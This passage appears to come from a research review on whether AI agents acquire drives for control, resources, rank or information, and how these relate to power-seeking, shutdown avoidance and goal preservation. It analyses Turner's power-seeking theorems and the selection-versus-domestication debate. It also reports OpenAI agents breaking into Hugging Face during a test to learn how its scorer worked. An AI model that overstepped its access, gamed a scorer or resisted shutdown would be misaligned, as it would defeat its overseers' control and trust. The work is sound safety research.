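Another difference is that people cooperate, compete and learn from each other, and give status to those who seem able to help them. An agent that trains alone has nobody to outrank or impress, so its outer loop can't select for a drive for rank. Outer loops include such social pressures only if the agents' scores depend on other agents, as in the simulations of predators and prey.

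The last difference is how much the outer loop can pass on. The human genome has about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain has many trillions of connections. Genes can specify some instincts, but selection has to leave most of the details to learning. An outer loop that passes on only a handful of reward weights is limited in the same way, but one that adjusts every weight in a large network can store the behaviour itself, including ways of exploring that need no reward. Natural evolution is therefore a much better guide to the first kind of search than to the second.

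## Whether such drives amount to power-seeking

An outer loop that passes on only a few reward weights could still pass on one that rewards control. An agent with that drive would seek power, in the sense that it would try to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes. But an agent without the drive can also seek power because it helps the agent get something else. Much of the worry about power-seeking AI is about power as a means, so evidence about drives is only indirectly relevant to it.

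### Power as a means to other goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any ultimate goal would want to survive, preserve its own desires, improve itself and acquire resources. He called these drives, but the agent wants them only for what they lead to, so they are not drives in the sense used here. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this idea instrumental convergence and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, people might be able to predict that a very intelligent agent will seek power without knowing what it ultimately wants.

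For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two branches. One leads to a single end state, in which people switch the agent off. The other leads to a choice among three end states, in all of which the agent stays on. Only the end state brings reward, and the rewards for the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so three quarters of reward functions drawn this way favour the larger branch, although none of them rewards having options.

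Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general version that doesn't need independent draws. They compare each reward function with the versions of it that assign the same rewards to different states. An agent that gets 9 for being off and 4, 2 and 1 for the other three end states will choose to be switched off. But only 6 of the 24 ways to assign those four rewards give the 9 to being off. The other 18 favour the larger branch.

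The original theorems showed that at least half of the rearrangements favour the position with more options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three quarters for a toy environment in which the agent can be off or settle in any of three other states. They suggest that the tendency may be far stronger in richer environments such as the video game Pac-Man, where perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

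Turner and colleagues also measure power numerically, roughly as the average reward an agent could get from its position if its reward function were chosen at random. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, one that can settle in either of two states has 2/3, and one that can settle in any of three has 3/4. Each additional option increases power, but by less than the one before.

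These results apply to agents that plan perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. They also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. If it cares only about the next state and rewards are independent draws, the two branches are equally likely to be best, however many end states lie beyond them. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for far-sighted agents under most reward functions. They conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it.

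### Power as its own reward

An agent rewarded only for empowerment always takes the larger branch, whatever the end states contain, because a choice among three end states gives it 1.58 bits and being off gives it 0. Once inside that branch, an agent with a goal goes straight to its favourite end state, while the empowerment agent prefers to wait if it can, because every end state leaves it with only one future.

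A novelty agent goes to a state it has not visited yet, then moves on. If researchers run the experiment four times and the agent remembers earlier runs, it will visit each of the four end states once, including being off. It therefore takes the larger branch in three of the four runs but has no lasting preference for that branch.

Most agents with a drive would have other rewards too, so the weight of the drive matters. Suppose an agent gets 0.9 for being off and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 for the other end states. Power is useless to it as a means, since what it wants most is to be off. Now add a reward of $w$ for each bit of empowerment it has on entering a branch. The larger branch becomes the better choice only when

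$$0.6 + 1.58\,w > 0.9$$

which requires a $w$ above 0.19. With a smaller weight, the agent has a real drive for control and still lets people switch it off.

### What each drive leads to

A *control* drive gives an agent the same direct reason to avoid shutdown as to avoid death. But an agent that measures its empowerment over the next 10 steps has no reason to resist people who plan to switch it off in 50 steps. The drive also weakens as the agent's options grow, though it never satiates completely. Because empowerment is logarithmic, going from two possible outcomes to three adds 0.58 bits, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds only 0.0014. Suppose the agent gets 0.1 for each bit and loses 0.5 in some other reward if it harms a neighbour. Taking the neighbour's territory would then increase the agent's total reward only if it multiplied the agent's possible outcomes by more than 32.

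An agent with a control drive also has a reason to care what others do. In the model that Shah and colleagues used, each agent treats the others' actions as noise that makes its own influence less reliable. The agent can reduce this noise by restraining the others, as the stronger pendulum did, or by settling into an arrangement in which they interfere with each other less.

With a *resource* drive, how an agent responds to shutdown depends on whether it gets its reward for gaining things or for having them. Suppose coins stop counting after the tenth. An agent that has eight coins and gets one point for each new one would lose at most 2 points by being switched off. An agent that has ten coins and gets one point per coin at every step would lose 1,000 points if it had 100 steps left. Both agents satiate, so neither collects an eleventh coin. But the second has a strong reason to stay on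 and guard its coins, and a longer horizon makes that reason stronger. An agent whose reward never levels off would also keep taking coins that others need.

A *rank* drive sets an agent against others by definition. If it has 10 coins and its rival has 12, it can get ahead by gaining three or by destroying three of the rival's. How much it hoards depends on how much its rivals have, and an agent with no rivals has no reason to hoard. An agent with rivals also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because others could then overtake it. Satiation offers less protection here, because rank is never secure. A top-ranked agent that plans far ahead may even act against rivals that are currently weak. This is probably the most dangerous of the drives, but none of the simulated populations had the chance to evolve it.

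An *information* drive gives an agent a reason to keep running for as long as it has something to learn. In a small world it will eventually run out of things to learn, but in an open-ended one it may not. Agents without the drive also seek information. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that free information never takes options away from an agent, since the agent can always ignore it. An agent with the drive would also give up other things for information it can't use. It might collect instruments and data more than money, and it would have more reason to study other agents than to dominate them, though being studied by a powerful agent could still be unpleasant.

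A *novelty* drive gives an agent no direct reason to hoard, because a second identical coin isn't new. A short-sighted novelty agent might switch itself off, if being off counts as a state it hasn't tried. An agent that looks further ahead would leave switching off until last, because it can't try anything new afterwards. Turner and colleagues note that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game. Any drive is also a goal, so even a drive that has nothing to do with power can lead an agent to seek power as a means of satisfying it.

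### Objections to power-seeking by default

Power can be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. He thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from the usefulness of power to the prediction that agents will pursue it. A superintelligent agent might be able to get power easily, but anyone who claims to know nothing about its desires can't assume that it wouldn't mind what getting power involves. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means for something to promote a goal.

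Gallow investigates what an agent would choose if its desires were random. In a one-off decision between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring it much more power. For sequences of decisions, however, his conclusion matches the branch example. Suppose an agent can take only one of five different prizes, each offered on a different day. The first prize has a one in five chance of being its favourite, so the agent will probably wait.

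However, an agent that tends to keep its choices open won't necessarily tend to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires that plans its whole course in advance will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin that way. The example works only because the safe option ends the game, and staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices. But it shows that whether such an agent favors survival depends on the situation. Gallow makes the same point about getting rid of people. They could threaten an agent's future choices, but a world without them might also offer fewer choices.

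He also finds that agents with random desires will often preserve them. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. If its preferences about the three results are independent and random, then two times out of three its favourite will be one of the two in which it keeps its desires. Such an agent might resist people who wanted to switch it off to change it. But this is only a tendency, and Rhyss (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

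Thorstad (2026) says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an argument for catastrophe has to show that agents will want power enough to permanently disempower humanity. He gives the example that he hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people in them.

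Thorstad doesn't think the theorems of Turner and colleagues show that agents will want enough power to disempower people. An agent that avoids shutdown would be harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower people, but avoiding shutdown doesn't explain why it would try. An agent could equally want more options so that it could help people.

He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In all of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states and the other branch still has three. By the same counting argument, 97% of reward functions favour Dreamland, so designers could keep most agents harmless by offering it. A defender of the theorems could object that a sensible agent would treat 96 ways of counting sheep as nearly equivalent.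 But then the number of end states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown fails as well.

An agent with a control drive doesn't face this dilemma. If its sensors can tell the 96 states apart, it will enter Dreamland even if the differences between them don't matter, because Dreamland offers it 6.58 bits and the other branch 1.58. This makes the agent a more reliable power-seeker than one with random goals, but also easier to divert, much as a reset button diverted Metoyer's agents.

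Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. As in the branch example, three quarters of the rearrangements of the person's values favour one of the crimes. This doesn't make the person 75% likely to commit one, because the process that produced their values made some rearrangements far more likely than others.

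This is a good objection to predicting behaviour by counting reward functions, and it makes evidence about selection important. Because an outer loop doesn't choose rewards at random, it could make agents much less likely to seek power than we would expect from the count, or much more likely if it favours a reward for control. Thorstad expects capable agents to learn decent values from imperfect training. He reports that GPT-4o, an older language model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the chance.

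### Which kind of power

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that allows everything another does and more, and may accept some risk to get there. If the position improves the agent's chances of achieving *any* goal, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

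But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which of two positions an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. The decision in his proof can be illustrated with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

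Which position is better depends on the agent's goals. An agent that is easy to please gets 1 from every outcome except one, which gives it 0. An agent that is hard to please gets 1 from a single outcome and 0 from the rest. Empowerment can be calculated without knowing the goals:

| Measure | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, easy to please | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expected reward, hard to please | 0.33 | 0.50 |
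| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

An agent with a control drive would prefer to rule out an outcome, because its choice then carries more information about what happens. This is the wrong kind of power for an agent that few outcomes satisfy. A built-in reward for empowerment can therefore lead an agent away from the power most useful for its other goals, and empowerment is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a position is.

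Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help an agent achieve nearly any goal. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life, the thesis may predict very little.

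One person can also have power in his sense without reducing anyone else's. If friends ordering a pizza would each give way to any of the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. They compete for power only if they want different things and refuse to give way.

Finally, Tarsney considers agents with a built-in attraction or aversion to seeking power. He finds it natural to assume that the two are equally likely when nothing is known about the agent. Someone who knows how the agent came about may be able to estimate the odds more accurately.

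### Wild selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will favour power-seeking. Competing companies and armed forces copy and deploy the AI systems that help them win. Systems vary, new versions resemble old ones, and some spread more than others, which is enough for natural selection to occur. Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish systems, which gain influence and act to preserve themselves, over more restrained ones.

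Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the selection of AI systems is more like domestication. Wolves competed for food and mates, but people chose which dogs to breed and often chose tame ones. AI developers can similarly look ahead and keep the systems that are obedient and harmless, even under ruthless competition. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be serious if AI systems escaped supervision and began to reproduce by themselves.

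The disagreement is partly about what "selfish" means. Wheat has spread over much of the world because people find it useful, and it has no motives. Selection favours whatever gets a system copied. If systems get copied because customers like them, Hendrycks's premises could all be true and selection could still produce an agent with no drive for control. He also needs the claim that gaining power helps a system to spread. That claim is much more plausible for systems that control their own copying than for those that depend on a developer's approval.

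Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. Breeders have produced fighting cocks as well as lapdogs. An army might want a system that is good at taking territory, and an investment firm might want one that never stops acquiring money. People could then select for a drive for power because they meant to use that drive themselves.

Like breeders, developers can select only on what they observe. Suppose one system helps because it finds helping rewarding, while another finds control rewarding and helps because helpful systems currently get more access. If they behave identically in every test, they get the same score. Domestication would remove a drive for control only if the tests included situations in which the drive changed the system's behavior.

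### Rewarding the empowerment of people

Developers don't have to leave an AI's drives to selection, and some researchers propose rewarding an AI for people's empowerment instead of its own. Such an AI wouldn't need to know what someone wants, because it would try to leave them able to get many different things. Turner and colleagues cite earlier studies of games between an agent and a human, in which agents that minimised the human's empowerment behaved like adversaries and agents that maximised it were helpful.

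In a more recent test with the linked pendulums, although with both agents simulated, Shah and colleagues had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment while the left-hand agent continued to maximise its own. The left-hand agent then got its pendulum upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not when each agent maximised its own empowerment. It is encouraging that a stronger helper could support a weaker partner, but this also means that an agent rewarded for empowering someone else can have a reason to become more powerful itself.

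In another simulation, 99 members of a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of the remaining one, the chosen leader. They lined up with each other while the leader moved the opposite way, which increased the leader's control over its direction but reduced their own. Designers might want this result if the leader were a person and the others were AI systems, but it would be a serious failure if the others were people too.

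Any such proposal therefore has to settle whose options count. Suppose a helper can either give Ann eight options and Ben one, or give each of them two. The first choice gives Ann 3 bits of empowerment and Ben 0, for a total of 3, while the second gives them 1 bit each, for a total of 2. A helper that maximises the total will favour Ann, while one that prioritises whoever has least will treat them equally. The definition of empowerment doesn't favour either rule, so choosing between them is an ethical decision.

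The objective also counts the off switch as just another option. If a person can bring about sixteen futures and the switch adds a seventeenth, removing it reduces the person's empowerment by only 0.09 bits. The helper could more than make up for this by adding two futures of some other kind. Designers could give the switch extra weight, but then that weight, rather than the general goal of empowering people, would protect the switch.

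People also give up options on purpose when they marry, sell a house or eat the last piece of cake. A helper that maximised their options would have a reason to interfere. It can even be rational to prefer having fewer options because, as Gallow points out, choosing among more of them takes more deliberation.

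## Which current AI training leaves room for inherited drives

Most of the outer loops that gave agents built-in drives in earlier experiments worked on simple agents in small simulated worlds. Developers train today's leading AI systems differently, and their methods mostly leave an outer loop little opportunity to build in a drive, whatever the loop selects for.

### What an outer loop needs

For an inherited drive to be useful, an agent has to learn from reward during its life, because a drive works by changing what the agent learns. The life also has to be long enough for the agent to use what it finds. If the life is too short, selection may favour a fixed routine, as it did for Lange and Sprekeler's short-lived agents.

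Selection can produce a drive only if the outer loop can change the reward the agent learns from, or something that serves the same function. Otherwise, selection can still produce learned exploration.

Selection must also act on how well agents do over their whole lives, in environments that vary. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, selecting on single-episode scores gives too little weight to exploration, and features of the environment that never change favour narrow drives over curiosity.

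An outer loop that meets all three conditions could produce a generic drive, but better memory or learned exploration might serve the same purpose instead.

In 2019, Jeff Clune proposed that researchers try to produce general intelligence with AI-generating algorithms, which would search for network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments all at once. No existing system does all of this, but several do part of it. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) presents DiscoRL, a learning rule discovered by an outer loop. Other systems have a language model write reward functions, or evolve computer programs, including the programs that turn language models into coding agents. The table compares these systems with the reinforcement learning that developers use to train language models.

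| System | What is varied | What is scored | Where a drive could be stored | Main obstacle to a generic drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generating algorithms | Architectures, learning algorithms, environments | How well agents learn | Learning rule or starting weights | Still a proposal |
| DiscoRL | Learning rule | Performance of learning agents | Learning rule | Reward is fixed, though the rule can work around it |
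| Language models that write reward code | Reward function | Results on a chosen task | Reward code | Usually a narrow range of tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own program | Coding problems solved | Program and instructions | Agents don't learn from reward |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | An automated test | Program, if it is a learning agent | Most programs aren't learning agents |
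| Reinforcement learning of language models | Model weights | Reward for answers and actions | Weights | No outer loop changes the reward |

### A learning rule that can work around the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers write the rule by which an agent changes after each experience. DiscoRL's rule is a neural network that starts with random weights. A large population of agents learns by this rule, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform and calculates how to adjust the rule so they perform better. Like Zheng and colleagues' search for learned rewards, DiscoRL uses calculated adjustments instead of breeding.

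Gaspard (2026) explains in *GREMLIN* that the rule takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. The environments' rewards are fixed, but the rule doesn't have to follow them closely. If an agent tries an unfamiliar action and gets no reward, a conventional rule without an exploration bonus would usually not make that action more likely. A discovered rule could still raise the action's target probability, for example from 10% to 20%. If it did this for unfamiliar actions in general, the agent would learn as though novelty were rewarding.

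A drive stored in this way would probably be general. The same rule can train agents with different observations and different numbers of actions, so it can't easily encode a preference for one game's keys or coins. Oh and colleagues first discovered a rule on 57 Atari games, then a stronger one, Disco103, on a wider set of 103 environments. Both also did well in games not used in the search. The agents had lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps, according to Gaspard, so exploration had time to be useful. However, the outer loop adjusts the rule while agents are still learning, so benefits that come much later in their lifetimes may count for little.

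DiscoRL therefore comes closer than any other system in the table, apart from Clune's proposal, to meeting the conditions for a generic drive.

### What researchers found inside it

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that such a search can find new concepts. The 2020 search produced a rule with its own alternative to value functions, the estimates of future reward on which most reinforcement learning relies. Agents trained with DiscoRL also make predictions that nobody has assigned a meaning to. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions identify events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices among its actions.

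Both curious and cautious agents could use a prediction of their own future indecision, and the prediction itself doesn't reward them for seeking or avoiding indecision. To find a drive, researchers would have to show that the rule pushes agents towards certain situations even when there is no reward.

There is some evidence of a weaker push towards exploration. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained agents with Disco103 alongside partners that were also learning. They report that the unassigned predictions help keep a policy from collapsing onto too few actions. This is useful, but it is closer to random movement than to curiosity because it doesn't direct the agent towards anything new. The entropy they report for the predictions, 8.485 nats, also needs explaining, because a single distribution over 600 categories can't exceed about 6.4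 nats.

A more direct test is DeepSea, a grid in which an agent reaches the only large reward by making an unbroken series of correct moves. In the standard version, each correct move carries a small penalty, which gives an agent that hasn't yet found the reward a slight reason to turn back. Such an agent can keep heading toward the reward only by luck or because of something built into its learning rule. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, counted how many runs found the reward at least once in 12,000 episodes. A2C and DQN are standard methods designed by people.

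| Grid depth | Disco103 | A2C | DQN | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 100 of 100 |
| 14 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75 of 100 |
| 16 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 32 of 100 |

The results for random play are about what you would expect if each move were a coin toss. At depth 14, a random player needs 13 correct moves in a row, which happens once in 8,192 episodes on average, so it has about a 77% chance of finding the reward within 12,000 episodes.

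Disco103 did worse than random play at every depth. A strong reward for novelty should have done much better, because a 14-by-14 grid has only 196 squares to explore. Luo's study is small and tests one rule in one kind of grid, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Any exploration drive in Disco103 is too weak or too specialised to help here, even though the outer loop met most of the conditions for building one in.

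The result may reflect the games used in the search. If ordinary random variation finds enough reward in most of them, selection will do little to favour anything more directed. This problem is worse in Gaspard's follow-up. He discovered a rule using 16 games that were themselves random neural networks, a small step towards the automatically generated environments in Clune's proposal. In all 26 games tested, agents trained with this rule did better than agents trained with the version from before the search. But his generated games give a reward at every step, partly for matching a randomly generated strategy. Gaspard acknowledges that even an agent that outperforms this strategy may not have needed to explore.

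The outer loop for Disco103 used single-agent environments, so there is no reason to expect a drive for rank in the rule. Luo and Li also found that the rule does not account for how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns. An agent with a drive to control others could exploit that influence.

### Language models that write rewards

When a language model writes the reward function, the outer loop can change the reward directly. In *EvoNav* (2026), a language model writes reward functions for robot navigation as Python code, starting from a simple existing function. The system trains a robot with each function, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Metoyer describes earlier work in which rewards found by this kind of search beat expert-written ones on most tasks.

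EvoNav's reward functions take only the robot's current state as input. A novelty bonus needs a record of earlier states, so the search couldn't produce such a bonus unless the code kept its own record. Zheng and colleagues' reward networks did badly under a similar restriction. EvoNav's restriction would be easy to remove, but the scores would still come from one kind of task, so selection wouldn't particularly favour rewards that were useful elsewhere.

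Language models have learned from papers about curiosity, so a novelty bonus in code they write might come from the literature rather than from selection. Researchers could check by comparing how often the bonus appears in the first drafts and in later generations. If it were common from the start and became no more common, its presence would be weak evidence that selection favours it.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach to search for learning rules. Such a search could store a drive in readable code, which would be much easier to inspect than DiscoRL's network.

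### Coding agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine looks more like biological evolution. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each made up of a language model and a program that directs the model's work. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a run of 80 rounds. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and the parent studies records of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own program. The new agent then tries 10 coding problems, and may go on to 50 and then 200.

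These agents inherit a lot, but they don't learn from reward during their lives. The search changes the program while the language model stays the same. Suppose a new version of the program includes an instruction to read every file in a project before changing anything. If agents with this instruction solve more problems, later agents will probably inherit it, and they may seem curious. But the instruction is an inherited habit, and no reward makes reading files attractive to the agent.

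The system does have a built-in preference for exploring, but it is in the outer loop. The rule for choosing parents favours agents with high scores and agents with few children, so that the system tries less-used branches of the family tree. Researchers wrote this preference into the rule, so it didn't evolve in the agents.

Later versions change how selection works but don't add the missing kind of learning. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how productive its descendants are. This measure is closer to biological fitness, and it could favour an agent that keeps unusually good records, even if only its descendants benefit from them.

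*Hyperagents* (2026) points out that earlier systems of this kind improve mainly at coding. Coding skill also helps an agent edit its own code, whereas skill at poetry probably wouldn't. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also change its procedure for making changes. Such a system could in principle add a learning process with its own reward, where a drive could be stored.

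*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes another successor, Dream-RSI, which replays the histories of earlier discoveries to improve its exploration policies and leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged. Dream-RSI learns to explore in a way that needs no drive.

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write programs, scores them automatically and evolves the best ones. An evolved program that multiplies numbers faster doesn't learn from reward, so it can't have a drive. AlphaEvolve could also evolve the reward function of a learning agent, which might meet the conditions. But Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that people still define the problem and the score for systems like this, however freely they search.

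### Reinforcement learning of language models

Developers usually train a language model on a large amount of text and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as coding. The tasks can be long and varied, but the developers choose the reward, and training adjusts only the model's weights. A deployed model normally receives no reward, so it acts on what it has already learned.

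New models often start from the weights of earlier ones. This inheritance is Lamarckian, because what one model learned can pass to the next. If a model learned to inspect its surroundings because this once led to better scores, its successor could inherit the habit without any search over rewards. Although such a habit isn't a drive, an inherited habit of seeking access could be just as dangerous.

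Developers can also add a drive on purpose. *CDE* (2025) adds a curiosity bonus to the reinforcement learning of language models, rewarding a model for answers that it finds surprising. The bonus can't exceed a certain fraction of the task reward, which is meant to stop the model from collecting it with strange but poor answers. Amayuelas and colleagues object that the bonus rewards unusual output, which may have nothing to do with learning about the world.

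Researchers designed this bonus, so it isn't evidence that selection favours curiosity. An outer loop could provide such evidence if it varied the size and type of the bonus across many training runs, allowed it to be zero, and scored the resulting models on a wide range of new tasks. Each candidate would need a full training run, so the search would be very expensive for a large model.

Evolving instructions takes less compute. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search over system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. An evolved prompt could include an instruction to investigate anything unusual. That instruction could affect what the model learns by changing what it does during training, but the reward would stay the same.

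### Are language-model agents curious?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore randomly and aren't curious. By their definition, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them, and retains what it learns after the observations have left its context. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose its own questions.

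They give the example of an agent that studies a new material. An agent without curiosity might think of many hypotheses and test them in an arbitrary order. A curious agent would work out which experiment best distinguishes the hypotheses, run it, and use the result to choose the next one. They find that most current published designs lack at least one feature their definition requires. For example, an agent that stores notes on past failures doesn't meet the definition if it never chooses an action because of what it might learn.

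The definition is useful but leaves out instrumental exploration, as when a coding agent runs a failing test to find the bug. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that such choices come from the task reward. That is a good reason to deny that the agent has a drive, but not to call its exploration random. The recurrent networks of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also had fixed weights, yet they learned each new bandit problem through their activations.

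Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model's predictions can improve as its context fills up. They also say that when researchers can't see how a system works, they should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the system lacks it. For these cases they propose behavioural tests, such as giving an agent several actions that are about equally good for its task and seeing whether it prefers the most informative one. The test should also include information that the agent can't use, as with the map in the bus world.

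The little evidence they cite includes a 2026 study by Leon Engländer and colleagues, which found that agents discover useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it. This doesn't look like a strong drive to learn, though it could also be a failure of attention or planning.

OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The incident doesn't show an inherited drive for information, because evolutionary search did not produce these agents and knowing how a scorer works obviously helps an agent score higher.

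### Do they seek control?

In 2025, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a way to estimate the empowerment of language-model agents from their interactions in text. They found that agents with more empowerment tended to do better at their tasks. This is some evidence that empowerment is a useful measure of capability, and estimating it could help people notice when an agent is gaining influence.

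Having more control over their environment doesn't show that the agents seek empowerment. An agent that uses a web browser well can reach more pages than one that keeps clicking on broken links, even if both are only trying to buy a train ticket. The extra control could be a by-product of skill with the browser.

A better test would give an agent two equally fast ways to finish a task, one of which also gives it access to accounts the task doesn't require. An agent that consistently chose the extra access might have a general preference for control, or it might have learned in training that extra access is often useful. Researchers could make the access clearly useless and repeat the choice many times, but a language model with fixed weights might keep a learned habit indefinitely. Continuing to choose the useless access is therefore weaker evidence of a drive in such a model than in an animal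 that keeps learning.
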